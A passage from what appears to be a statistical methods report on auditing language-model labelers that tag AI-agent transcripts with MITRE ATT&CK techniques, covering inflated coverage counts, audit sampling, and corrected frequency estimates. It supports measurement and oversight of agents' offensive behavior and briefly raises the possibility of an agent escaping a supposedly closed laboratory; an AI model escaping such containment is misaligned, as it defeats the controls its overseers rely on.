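| Correct peptides (calculated) | about 708 | about 931 |

The ten runs used the same mixture, so few new correct peptides were left to find after the first. Correct entries rose by less than a third, while false entries rose more than sixfold. A second test used yeast and a 1% limit on false matches. The share of false peptides rose only from 1.1% to 2.4% as the number of matches grew 3.5-fold. Yeast has thousands of proteins, so the extra spectra probably continued to yield new correct peptides. By analogy, inflation should be worst for an agent that repeats a small set of techniques over a long transcript.

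The parallel depends on the size of the catalogue. The 2012 review *Current challenges in software solutions for mass spectrometry-based quantitative proteomics* notes that false matches in a large database typically produce proteins with a single match. With a small database and many spectra, false matches are more likely to fall on proteins that also have correct matches. The table's 18-protein database is an extreme case because every protein in it was in the sample, so a false match could add a false peptide but not a false protein.

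An actual ATT&CK labeler probably falls between the evenly scattered example, which is closer to the protein problem, and the 30 look-alikes. Version 18 has 691 Enterprise entries, and most agents presumably use a small fraction of them, so false labels can add many techniques that an agent never used. But protein databases have many thousands of entries, so false ATT&CK labels will land on the same entry more often than false protein matches do. A language model is also likely to favor some wrong answers over others, which makes its errors less random than false spectrum matches.

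Protein researchers also found that a correction can overshoot. They commonly add decoys, made-up sequences that cannot be in the sample, and use the number of decoys matched to estimate the number of false entries. In very large data sets this estimate is too high. *Reanalysis of ProteomicsDB* (The, Samaras and colleagues, 2022) explains that a false match can land on a protein that really is in the sample, whereas a match to a decoy always creates a false entry. Subtracting one technique from an ATT&CK list for every false label would overcorrect in a similar way. In the scattered example, it would subtract 540 from 401 and leave a negative number of techniques.

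### Requiring a minimum number of labels

Listing a technique only if it has at least five labels removes nearly all the false techniques in the scattered example. An unused technique there averages one false label and has only a 0.4% chance of reaching five, so about 2 of the 341 false techniques remain. The same rule removes almost none of the 30 look-alikes, because they average 18 false labels each.

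The table shows how many false techniques remain under different minimums. In the last column, errors cluster. The labeler still makes 540 false labels on 10,000 actions, scattered over all the unused techniques, but each mistake repeats on five actions in a row. This could happen in a pipeline like the one in *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights*, where the model's input includes the techniques it has already inferred.

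| Minimum labels | Scattered, 10,000 actions | Scattered, 100,000 actions | 30 look-alikes, 10,000 actions | Runs of five, 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 341 | 540 | 30 | 98 |
| 2 | 143 | 540 | 30 | 98 |
| 5 | 2 | 524 | 30 | 98 |
| 20 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

A minimum that suits one transcript can be too low for a longer one. At 100,000 actions, a minimum of five leaves 524 false techniques, and the minimum must rise to 20 to bring that back down to about 2. Matrix Science gives similar arithmetic for proteins. If 180 false matches fall at random on 16,727 mouse proteins, only one protein gets two of them, so requiring two matches is safe. With 1,800 false matches, 87 proteins get two and 3 get three, and the company suggests that users may then want to require at least three.

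A minimum also removes real techniques. If an agent used a technique four times or fewer, correct labels alone can't reach five. If it used the technique exactly five times, a labeler with a sensitivity of 0.9 marks all five uses only 59% of the time. This loss doesn't show up in the example because the agent uses every technique about 167 times. In a real intrusion, an agent may run commands at nearly every step but need to break in only once. A minimum of five would then keep Command and Scripting Interpreter and drop Exploit Public-Facing Application, even if both labels were right.

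Protein researchers have argued over this trade-off. Many adopted a "two-peptide rule", which accepts a protein only if at least two different peptides support it, because proteins with a single match are more error-prone. Their error rate can be more than ten times the rate for individual matches, according to *Computational approaches to protein inference in shotgun proteomics* (2012). But Gupta and Pevzner (2009) found that the rule removed proportionally more real-database proteins than decoys, which raised the share of false entries. They recommended abandoning the rule and estimating the error rate of the protein list directly.

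Other work suggests that the rule also discards correct identifications. In *Comparative Omics-Driven Genome Annotation Refinement* (2012), a study of *Yersinia* bacteria, more than 96.7% of the proteins identified by a single peptide also had independent evidence that their gene was active. This supports the identifications only if randomly chosen genes would have such evidence much less often. *A Practical Guide to Small Protein Discovery and Characterization Using Mass Spectrometry* (2022) describes the rule as a poor fit for small proteins, which often yield only one detectable peptide, and recommends several separate observations of that peptide instead. A technique that an agent needs only once can't be observed repeatedly in this way, so someone has to check the label.

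Lowering the false positive rate is often a better use of effort. Dobi and colleagues tune their prompts to produce as few false positives as possible while keeping recall above a set level. If a stricter prompt cut the false positive rate to 0.00001 and the sensitivity to 0.6 in the scattered example, the labeler would miss 40% of true uses but still find all 60 techniques, because each has so many uses. Only about 51 false techniques would remain, and the list would shrink from 401 to 111. The labeler would again lose techniques that the agent used only once, missing 40% of them.

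A majority vote among several labelers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three labelers each had a false positive rate of 0.0001 and erred independently, two of them would almost never put the same false label on the same action, and the expected number of false labels would drop from 540 to less than one. The Pinterest results suggest that labelers' errors are rarely independent. In one policy area, a vote among three language models had the same false positive rate as the best of the three, and in another its rate was 1.2 percentage points higher than the best model's.

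### When the count is too low

Labeling error can also make the list of techniques too short. If an agent used a technique k times and the labeler misses each use independently with probability 1 − r, the technique receives no correct label with probability (1 − r)^k. The list is too short on average when the expected number of techniques lost this way exceeds the expected number falsely added.

Undercounting is more likely in short transcripts because they contain few actions that could be mislabeled. If the labeler from the example, with its sensitivity of 0.9, reads a transcript of 20 actions, each with a different technique, it misses 2 techniques and adds 1.2 false ones on average, so it lists about 19. The same labeler listed 401 techniques for a transcript of 10,000 actions that contained only 60. Two agents with equally broad behavior can therefore receive very different counts if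 one of them runs for longer.

Low sensitivity lowers the technique count most when an agent uses many techniques only once. Suppose that 40 of the 60 techniques occur once each and the labeler's sensitivity is 0.4. It then misses 24 of the 40. If its false labels all fall on the same 10 unused techniques, the list contains 46 techniques, 14 fewer than the agent used. Misses can repeat just as false labels do, so a labeler that fails to recognize one agent's way of carrying out a technique may miss it every time, even if the agent uses it often. Misses and false labels can also offset each other, as happened for SolarWinds in the campaign study, so that the count looks about right even though the list omits some techniques that were used and includes others that weren't.

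Some labelers never assign rare labels, so both their sensitivity and their false positive rate for those techniques are zero. A classifier trained on the 50 common techniques in TRAM2, for example, cannot assign any others. It can score well on data where those 50 make up most of the labels, but if an agent used 60 techniques, the classifier will list at least 10 too few, however long the transcript.

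## Designing and labeling the audit sample

An audit measures the automatic labeler's sensitivity and false positive rate for each technique on the agent's own transcripts. Experts label a random sample of the actions, and the auditor compares their labels with the automatic ones. Experts can read only a small part of a long transcript, so most of the design work is choosing which actions they label.

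### The procedure

1. Freeze the labeler. Fix the model version, the prompt, the ATT&CK version and the rule for what counts as use.
2. List every action in the transcripts, including the ones that received no label.
3. Divide the list into strata, which are groups to sample at different rates. The most useful division is between actions that received a given label and actions that did not.
4. Draw actions at random within each stratum, and record each action's probability of selection.
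5. Shuffle the sampled actions together and hide the machine's labels and explanations.
6. Have two experts label each action independently. They need the surrounding transcript, and "no technique" must be an allowed answer.
7. Settle the disagreements, but keep the original labels so that you can report how often the experts agreed.

Freezing the labeling model comes first because error rates can change with a new model. When Dobi and colleagues compared models on one Pinterest policy area, recall differed by 18 percentage points between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

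Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, followed much of this procedure on AI-agent transcripts, but labeled benchmark flaws rather than ATT&CK techniques. They built language-model "scanners" for four kinds of flaw, such as an answer left where the agent can read it. They froze the scanners, ran them on a test set and had people check 742 of the results. The scanners for leaked answers flagged almost every transcript from CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, probably because looking for off-limits information is part of the task there. An auditor whose transcripts come from several environments should therefore make each environment a stratum, or at least examine each environment's error rate separately.

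Hiding the machine's labels keeps the experts from being biased toward them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends this and random ordering. Mohl and colleagues let their test-set graders see the scanners' output, which may have made the scanners look better than they were.

Experts who label blind also miss things, however. Mohl and colleagues report flaws that their reviewers would have found difficult or impossible to spot without scanners. A reasonable compromise is to collect both blind labels first, then give the adjudicator every candidate label, including the machine's, without identifying the source of each.

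A single expert is not enough, because one person's mistakes can be more frequent than the errors under study. At Pinterest, replacing one reviewer with a majority vote of three lowered the false positive rate by 1.9 percentage points in one policy area and 1.3 in another, so a single reviewer's rate must have been at least that high. A rate of 1.9% is 190 times the rate of 0.0001 in the scattered example above, although Pinterest's test items were probably harder than ordinary shell commands.

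### What each design can estimate

Among 10,000 actions, the hypothetical labeler from earlier applied one technique's label correctly to 80 and wrongly to 99, and it missed 20 uses of the technique. In this example, the experts have time for about 200 checks, and the table compares three ways to use them.

| Design | Label precision | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 actions at random | Based on about 4 labels | 0.1% to 3.6%, if 2 false labels turn up | Based on about 2 true uses |
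| All 179 labeled actions | 45%, exactly | About 1%, with the help of the label count | No estimate |
| 100 labeled and 100 unlabeled actions, reweighted | 45%, give or take 7 points | About 1% | Very unstable |

A simple random sample can in principle estimate everything, but it contains few examples of anything rare. Here it has a 13% chance of including no true uses of the technique.

Checking the assigned labels directly measures only precision, but the auditor also knows how many labels there are. For a rare technique, that is nearly enough to calculate the false positive rate, because the uses the labeler missed hardly affect it. The experts find 99 false labels. The false positive rate is 99 divided by the number of actions without the technique, which is 10,000 minus the 80 known uses and any missed ones. Even if the labeler had missed 500 uses, the rate would be 99/9,420, or 1.05%,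 instead of 1.00%.

The stratified sample needs reweighting because it heavily overrepresents labeled actions. Each checked action gets a weight of one divided by its probability of selection. The 100 labeled actions represent 179, so each has a weight of 1.79, and the 100 unlabeled actions represent 9,821, so each has a weight of 98.21. Mohl and colleagues corrected their results this way after aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark.

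Those weights are also why the sensitivity estimate is so unstable. The 20 missed uses are spread over 9,821 unlabeled actions, so there is an 81% chance that the 100 checked actions include none of them. The estimated sensitivity is then 100%, although the true value is 80%. If the sample includes one missed use, it counts as 98 and the estimate drops to about 45%.

One remedy is to add a second labeler with a deliberately broad prompt. Suppose it flags 300 of the unlabeled actions, including 18 of the 20 misses. If experts check 100 of the 300, they should find about 6 misses, each of which counts as 3. The estimate will then usually fall between 73% and 93%. The auditor still has to sample the remaining 9,521 unlabeled actions, because the broad labeler can miss uses too. A miss found there would again carry a very large weight.

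### Checking only what the labeler flagged

Medical researchers call the error from selective checking verification bias. It arises because doctors rarely order a biopsy for someone whose scan looks normal. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among biopsied | Estimated diseased among all |
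|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

If researchers count only the 115 biopsied patients, the scan has a sensitivity of 91% (50 of 55) and a specificity of 58% (35 of 60). Begg and Greenes published the usual correction in 1983. It applies the disease rates found among biopsied patients to the unbiopsied patients with the same scan result, as in the last column. The corrected sensitivity is 57% (67 of 117), and the corrected specificity is 91% (350 of 383).

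An ATT&CK audit that checks only assigned labels cannot find techniques the labeler missed, so sensitivity calculated from it will always be 100%. Its precision estimate is still sound if the auditor draws the labels at random. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive values, the medical term that includes precision, stay unbiased when the decision to check depends only on the test result. The precision estimate becomes biased if the auditor picks labels that look suspicious.

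The mistake was common in medicine. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 found that 26% had verification bias that their authors had not recognized.

The correction works only if the checks of negative results find enough misses. In the 500-patient example, 5 diseased patients among the 40 with normal scans give a corrected sensitivity of 57%. With 2 it would be 77%, with 1 it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a real example in a 2004 study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. The study found no missed cases among the women checked and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case would have lowered that to 70%.

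### How many checks

Suppose experts check n actions that do not use a technique, and the labeler has marked none of them with it. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of this is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for f gives a 95% upper bound:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n checks find no false labels, the 95% upper bound on the false-label rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean checks, the rate could still be 1%. Showing that it is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 clean checks, or about 47,000 checks if one false label turns up. With two experts per action and two minutes per check, 30,000 actions take 2,000 hours, roughly a working year for one person. The labeler also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A labeler with a true rate of exactly 0.0001 has only a 5% chance of making no errors in 30,000 checks,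 while one with a tenth of that rate has a 74% chance.

Even that would not be enough to trust the raw list. In the scattered example, the rate had to be below 1 in 5.4 million, and establishing that would take about 16 million clean checks.

Estimating an average error rate over all techniques takes much less expert labeling than estimating one for each technique. An expert who writes down every technique in an action has in effect checked that action against the whole catalogue, so labeling 50 actions with a catalogue of 600 techniques covers 30,000 action-technique pairs. But the average does not show which techniques the errors affect, and the number of techniques listed as covered depends on that.

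Auditing the assigned labels is therefore usually the better use of expert time. The 341 false techniques in the scattered example have only 540 labels in total, so 540 checks of a few minutes each would identify them all, whereas a random sample would need 30,000 checks to bound the rate for even one technique. Checking every listed technique like this is also the most direct way to correct the count, which a later section covers.

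Estimating sensitivity takes a lot of labeling by any method, because only true uses of a technique provide information about it. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 100 verified positives are enough for a usable estimate. With that many positives and a true sensitivity of 0.85, the lower end of the interval is near 0.78. Finding 100 positives by random sampling requires reading about 1,000 transcripts if 10% of them contain what the scanner is meant to detect, and about 100,000 actions if the technique is used in 0.1% of them.

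Even the study's stratified sample contained fewer than 100 positives, so sensitivity was estimated much less precisely than specificity. For the tool-failure scanner based on GPT-5.4, estimated specificity was 0.89 (95% interval 0.88 to 0.90), and estimated sensitivity was 0.74 (95% interval 0.42 to 1.00).

The rule of three also applies to claims that something did not happen, if it is adjusted for missed cases. To show that fewer than 5% of transcripts contain a flaw, Mohl and colleagues require about 75 clean transcripts from human graders, assuming they catch 80% of flaws, and about 120 from a scanner that catches 50%. Both numbers equal 3/(0.05 × sensitivity). An auditor could use the same formula before stating that an agent rarely or never used a technique.

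There is no accepted standard for the size of such an audit, and *Seven simple steps* lists the question as open. Its example, a scanner that detects when an agent refuses a task, used 25% of the data, a share taken from earlier work. A fixed percentage is hard to justify for ATT&CK labels because the sample's usefulness depends on how many true uses and false labels it contains.

### Actions from the same run

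This arithmetic assumes that the checks are independent, but checks on actions from the same run often are not. An agent may repeat a command fifty times, and a labeler that mislabels it once will probably mislabel it every time.

The usual adjustment divides the number of checks by a design effect:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of actions checked per run and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same run. Suppose ρ is 0.1. If 1,000 checks come from 10 runs, with 100 from each, the effective sample is only 92. If they come from 200 runs, with 5 from each, it is 714.

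Clustering of actions within runs does no harm if the auditor draws actions at random from the full list and wants error rates for exactly those transcripts. It matters when the auditor picks a few runs and checks many actions in each, or wants to apply the rates to other runs by the same agent. An expert who has read a run to understand one action can label twenty more of its actions quickly. Checking fewer actions in each of more runs will usually give a better estimate, but each check will take longer.

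If the sample contains no errors, the auditor cannot estimate ρ from it, so the cautious choice is to count runs instead of actions. For example, if the labeler tends to make an error either throughout a run or not at all, 30,000 clean checks from 100 runs would support an upper bound of 3% on the error rate, not 0.01%.

### Three working audits

For Pinterest's daily measurement, Dobi and colleagues sample content with a probability proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from an existing safety model. They add a small constant to the score so that even the safest-looking items have some chance of selection. They divide by the selection probability when computing the estimate, so a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. In production, the sample contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as one weighted by views alone.

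Relying too heavily on the risk score can make the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power in a simulation with 10,000 draws, a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate, and the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. An ATT&CK auditor could use a second model's estimate of how likely each label is to be wrong as the risk score, but relying on it too heavily could cause the same problem.

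People check a random subsample of the items the language model labeled. Dobi and colleagues draw this subsample from the same weighted design because errors may be more common on risky or popular content, so a convenient test set would give the wrong error rates. Before launching a metric, they also compare the model's measurement with the majority vote of three people.

As a rule of thumb, they correct the published figure only when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured frequency, or when the gap between the model and human reviewers approaches the smallest change they want to detect. With a false positive rate of 0.0001, every technique with ten or fewer labels in 10,000 actions meets the first condition. Those are the techniques that inflate a coverage count, so a coverage claim will nearly always need the correction.

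The second audit comes from social science. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label about 3,000 emails for six categories. In the emails, members of the Apache Software Foundation evaluate open-source projects. On a test set of 120 emails, F1 ranged from 0.74 to 1.00. The researchers then drew 60 of the model's positive labels for each category from the full collection, and one of them checked all 360. Between 8% and 53% were wrong, depending on the category. The researchers call this a false-positive rate, but in this report's terms it is one minus label precision.

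To recover the other rates, they labeled a separate random sample of 150 emails, which gave the true frequency π and the share q that the model marked. With the precision p from the first sample, the whole confusion matrix follows, as shares of all emails:

- correct labels = qp
- false labels = q(1 − p)
- missed uses = π − qp.

For the worst category, comments on how well mentors did their job, π was 0.04, q was 0.047 and p was 0.47. The false positive rate was only about 2.6%, even though more than half of the positive labels were wrong. Estimated sensitivity was about 55%, but π is based on just 6 of the 150 emails, and with 5 the sensitivity estimate would be 66%. The larger sample of positives made the precision estimate more reliable but did not improve the estimate of misses.

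The person who checked the 360 labels also read the model's explanations. Dunivin and colleagues told that person to judge only from the email, but they acknowledge that the explanations may have influenced the result. The audit was still useful because it helped them improve their definitions. Many false labels came from emails that debated whether a criterion mattered without using it to judge a project, so the researchers had to tighten their rules and correct some of their own earlier labels. An ATT&CK audit will probably find similar false labels where an agent's written reasoning discusses a technique that the agent never tries. If a definition changes partway through the audit, the experts have to redo the labels they have already assigned.

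The third audit dealt with ATT&CK labels themselves. In the supply-chain study introduced earlier, *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, two researchers with experience imitating attackers independently reviewed the techniques GPT-5.1 had proposed for malicious code. In a precision review, they removed any technique whose behavior they could not find in the code. In a separate recall review, they compared the code with a record of the attack's steps to find techniques the model had missed. They settled disagreements by discussion, most of which concerned the choice of sub-technique or code with more than one possible purpose.

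Separating the precision review from the recall review is sensible, because people striking out wrong labels may not notice missing ones. The recall review also had an independent record to work from. The precision review could not be blind, since the reviewers started from the model's list. Counting the labels removed and added in such reviews gives estimates of list precision and list recall without extra reviewing.

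A coverage figure can be wrong even when the labels behind it were carefully reviewed. The study divides the 161 techniques it reports by the 216 Enterprise techniques in ATT&CK to get 75% coverage. But the 161 appear to include sub-techniques, since the study lists T1195.002 (Compromise Software Supply Chain) among the most common. Dividing by all 691 Enterprise techniques and sub-techniques in version 18 would give 23%.

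### Two checks that need few experts

An auditor can estimate the labeler's sensitivity by running scripts that use known techniques, mixing the records with the agent's transcripts, and counting how many of the planted uses the labeler marks. Planting a hundred uses of a rare technique takes far less work than finding a hundred real ones. Atomic Red Team's labeled scripts are suitable for this. The supply-chain study used Mythic, a tool for controlling compromised machines, which also tags the operator's tasks with ATT&CK techniques as it logs them.

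The records can also expose false labels, but only if the auditor knows everything the script does. A script built to demonstrate one technique may also use others, such as running a command in a shell, and labels for those techniques are correct.

Planted uses of a technique are probably easier to recognize than commands an agent improvises, so sensitivity measured on them is likely too high. Mohl and colleagues planted flaws in transcripts because natural ones were too rare to develop their scanners on, but they left the planted cases out of the performance figures.

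Labels for techniques that are impossible in the test environment can be used to estimate the false positive rate without reading transcripts. For example, in a laboratory with only Windows servers and no internet connection, the agent cannot use a technique that exists only on macOS or in a cloud service, so any such label is false. This check is a proposal modeled on the decoys used in protein research, not a method from a published ATT&CK study.

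Suppose 200 of the 600 techniques in the scattered example are impossible in the laboratory. Over 10,000 actions, that makes 2 million action-technique pairs for which any label must be wrong. At a false positive rate of 0.0001, the labeler would assign about 200 such labels, and about 126 of the impossible techniques would appear on the list, which would show an auditor that the list was badly inflated.

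The auditor should list the impossible techniques before looking at any labels, and the labeler must be free to choose from the full catalogue. A low count of impossible labels is weaker evidence of accuracy than a high count is of error. A language model that recognizes Windows commands may avoid macOS techniques but still confuse one Windows technique with another, so the false positive rate for techniques that are possible but unused could be much higher. Someone should also check a few of the impossible labels, because some would be correct if the agent had escaped a supposedly closed laboratory.

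## Correcting one technique's frequency with the confusion matrix

An audit estimates the labeler's sensitivity and false positive rate for a technique. Together with the label count, these rates give an estimate of how often the agent used the technique. For a rare technique, the estimate depends almost entirely on the false positive rate, which few audits measure precisely enough.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

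The estimator starts from the earlier formula for the share q of actions that receive a technique's label:

q = rπ + f(1 − π),

where π is the true frequency, r the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. Subtracting f from both sides gives q − f = π(r − f), so

π = (q − f)/(r − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator removes the labels that would appear even if the agent never used the technique. Each real use raises the chance of a label from f to r, so dividing by r − f converts the remaining labels into uses.

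Suppose a labeler assigns a technique to 60 of 10,000 actions, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.004. Then

π = (0.006 − 0.004)/(0.80 − 0.004) = 0.0025,

or about 25 uses. The labeler marks about 20 of them and adds about 40 false labels elsewhere, so only a third of the 60 labels are correct.

For a technique this rare, sensitivity affects the result less than the false positive rate does. A sensitivity of 0.6 would give 34 uses and a perfect sensitivity would give 20. Changing the false positive rate by only 0.001 in either direction would give 38 uses (at 0.003) or 13 (at 0.005).

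*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) explains that the result is a valid proportion only if f is smaller than r and q lies between them. The estimate is negative if q is below f and exceeds 100% if q is above r.

### When the false positive rate is uncertain

In practice, f comes from an audit. Suppose experts examined 1,000 actions that do not use the technique and found that the labeler had marked 4 of them. The estimate of f is 0.004, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.001 to 0.010. At the lower end, the formula gives about 61 uses of the technique. If f is 0.006, false labels account for all 60 labels, and above that the formula gives a negative number. So we cannot conclude from this audit that the agent used the technique at all, even though the best estimate is 25 uses.

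Experts could eventually settle the question by auditing more negatives, but if the error rate stayed at 0.004, they would have to check nearly 6,000 to bring the lower limit above zero. Reading the 60 labeled actions is much quicker. If 20 of the labels are correct, the technique belongs on the list, and dividing 20 by the sensitivity gives 25 uses without requiring f. If none is correct, the labeler could still have missed every use. But with a sensitivity of 0.8 and independent misses, if there were three uses, it would miss all of them less than 1% of the time.

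Correction can even be less precise than ignoring the labeler. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan–Gladen estimator to language models that grade other models' answers. They compare using human labels to correct a very large set of machine judgments with estimating the frequency from the same number of human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are both 99%, correction is more precise under their condition only for frequencies between about 1% and 99%. In the 60-label example, an estimate from the experts' labels on about 1,000 random actions would have less than half the variance of the corrected one. Neither estimate would be precise, because such a sample contains only two or three real uses of the technique.

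### Intervals for a corrected frequency

**The delta method** approximates the formula with a straight line near the estimate and adds up the variance from each input. With n labeled actions, m₀ audited negatives and m₁ audited true uses, the variance of the corrected frequency is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)².

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Suppose the sensitivity of 0.80 comes from 100 true uses, most of which would have to be planted or come from similar transcripts. The interval for the 60-label technique then runs from −28 to 78 uses. The false positive rate contributes 87% of the variance, the label count 13% and the sensitivity 0.2%. If the estimate is meant to describe only these 10,000 actions, the label count is exact, so its term drops out, but the interval hardly narrows.

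Near zero, the method does worst when an audit finds no errors, because the estimate of f and its contribution to the variance are then both 0. If the 1,000 audited negatives had contained no false labels, the interval would run from 55 to 95 uses. But by the rule of three, f could still be 0.003, which would mean only 38 uses.

**The bootstrap** replaces the variance formula with repeated resampling. Because errors cluster within runs, the analyst should resample whole runs:

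1. Draw runs at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data.
2. Pool their labels and audit results, and recalculate q, f and r. If an error rate came from separate test data, resample those data too.
3. Apply the Rogan–Gladen formula.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

The bootstrap does not assume that actions within a run are independent, but it needs more than a few runs to measure how much runs differ.

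*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026) uses a version of this procedure to study how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. On 164 hand-labeled pairs, it correctly labeled 61 of the 70 matches and mislabeled 3 of the 94 non-matches, for a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. For pairs from two human reviewers, the correction lowered the match rate from 6.0% to 3.4%.

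In each of 10,000 rounds, Kim and colleagues resampled papers and drew new values for sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions. The resulting interval, 0 to 7.7%, includes the possibility that human reviewers never make the same criticism. One more false match among the 94 would have lowered the estimate to 2.1%, and one fewer would have raised it to 4.6%. The hand-labeled set also contained no pairs from two human reviewers. In 29% of its non-matching pairs, the two criticisms concerned the same part of the paper, compared with about 9% of non-matching human pairs. If GPT-5.4's false matches came mainly from pairs about the same part of the paper, the correction subtracted too much.

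Sensitivity matters more for common categories. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, tested language models for authoritarian tendencies and used the same formula with a bootstrap. They estimated that 52% of EuroLLM 9B's open answers to psychological test items were authoritarian, with an interval from 33% to 100%. They counted an answer as authoritarian only if three judge models agreed, which probably made sensitivity low and r − f small, and dividing by a small, uncertain number produces a very wide interval.

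Like the delta method, the bootstrap handles zero errors poorly, because resampling an audit without false labels can never produce one. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a study of UK police records, has this weakness. Relins and Birks had a language model label 2,977 incident logs and reviewed 250 text segments by hand. They estimated how often each machine label corresponded to each human judgment, then resampled those rates instead of inverting the confusion matrix. After this correction, the share of incidents with signs of mental ill health fell from 29.4% to 22.9% (95% interval 19.4% to 26.7%), and the share with signs of homelessness fell from 9.7% to 2.9% (2.1% to 4.0%).

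Reviewers found no missed homelessness among 171 segments that the model had labeled as showing no evidence of it, so every resample also contained no misses. By the rule of three, the model could still have missed signs of homelessness in up to 1.8% of such segments. A miss rate that high would add roughly 1.6 percentage points to the estimate and take it above the reported upper limit.

**The Lang–Reiczigel interval**, published in 2014, changes the delta method so that an audit without errors no longer implies a perfect labeler. Lee and colleagues give the steps for a 95% interval:

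1. Add 1.92 labeled and 1.92 unlabeled actions to the transcript's counts. Add one correct and one incorrect result to the audited negatives, and do the same for the audited true uses.
2. Recalculate q, f, r and π from the adjusted counts.
3. Put the adjusted values and sample sizes into the delta method's variance formula.
4. Shift the center of the interval by 7.68 × [π r(1 − r)/m₁ − (1 − π) f(1 − f)/m₀]. This shift is usually tiny.
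5. Cut the interval off at 0 and 1.

For the 60-label technique, the interval is 0 to 74 uses. If the audit had found no false labels, it would be 34 to 98, and the lower end would be much more believable than the delta method's 55. The calculation requires the number of validation samples behind each error rate, as *Standardization of ELISA protocols for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* notes, so a labeler's published sensitivity and false positive rate are not enough on their own.

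Flor and colleagues compared interval methods on almost a million simulated data sets. The Lang–Reiczigel and Bayesian intervals contained the true frequency about 95% of the time, while the intervals from four older methods contained it much less often. Three of those four methods treat the error rates as exactly known. However, few of the simulated data sets resembled a technique used in 0.25% of actions, because they drew true frequencies evenly from 0 to 100%.

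Lee and colleagues also found that corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time in simulations, while intervals based on uncorrected judgments almost never did. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The corrected 95% intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

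To shorten the interval, Lee and colleagues recommend dividing the audit unequally, with

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/q − 1) × √[f/(1 − r)].

For the 60-label technique, this approximation gives about 23 negatives for each true use. It assumes an accurate labeler, for which q is close to π. Minimizing the variance formula with the corrected frequency instead gives about 63 negatives for each true use. With either ratio, nearly all the effort should go to negatives, unless the experts simply read the labels.

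**Bayesian models** treat π, r and f as unknown quantities between 0 and 1, so no estimate can be negative. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives each quantity a prior, a distribution of plausible values. The software then finds which combinations of values fit the label count and the audit results. With flat priors, which treat all values as equally plausible, the interval for the 60-label technique is about 0 to 60 uses.

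Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalyzed a medical survey with a similar problem. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 tested positive. In earlier trials, the test had given 2 false positives among 401 people without antibodies and detected 103 of 122 people with them. The researchers adjusted for differences between their sample and the county and reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected. Gelman and Carpenter's model, without that adjustment, gave 0 to 1.8%. As with the 60-label technique, the few false positives in the validation data meant that all the positive results could have been false.

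Gelman and Carpenter also combined validation data from several studies in a hierarchical model, which assumes that error rates vary around a common average. An ATT&CK analyst could do the same across techniques:

log[fₜ/(1 − fₜ)] ~ Normal(μ, σ²),

where fₜ is the false positive rate for technique t, μ is the typical value on this log-odds scale, and σ describes how much techniques differ. Suppose experts audit 1,000 actions for all 600 techniques and find 60 false labels in total, an average rate of 0.0001. For a technique with no false labels in the audit, the model would put the rate near or below that average. The audit of that technique alone would allow anything up to 0.003.

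This sharing can distort the estimates for look-alikes. In the earlier example, each look-alike had a false positive rate of 0.0018 and received about 18 false labels in 10,000 actions. An audit of 1,000 negatives has a 17% chance of finding none of a given look-alike's errors. If it finds none, the model would pull that look-alike's estimated false positive rate toward the average. At an estimated rate of 0.0001, the correction would turn the 18 false labels into about 19 uses of a technique that the agent never used. A model that allows a few techniques to have much higher error rates would reduce this risk, as would a separate average for known look-alikes.

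The results can also depend heavily on the priors. Gelman and Carpenter had only three studies of the test's sensitivity, too few to show how much it varied. With a weak prior on that variation, the upper limit for the infection rate rose to 16%, although only 1.5% of people had tested positive. A tighter prior gave an interval of 0.1% to 2.1%. An analyst should therefore report results under several priors. *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022) provides code for the analysis.

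A flat prior on π also cannot test whether the agent used a technique at all, because it assigns zero probability to π = 0. Such a test needs a separate prior probability that the agent never used the technique.

### Negative estimates and totals

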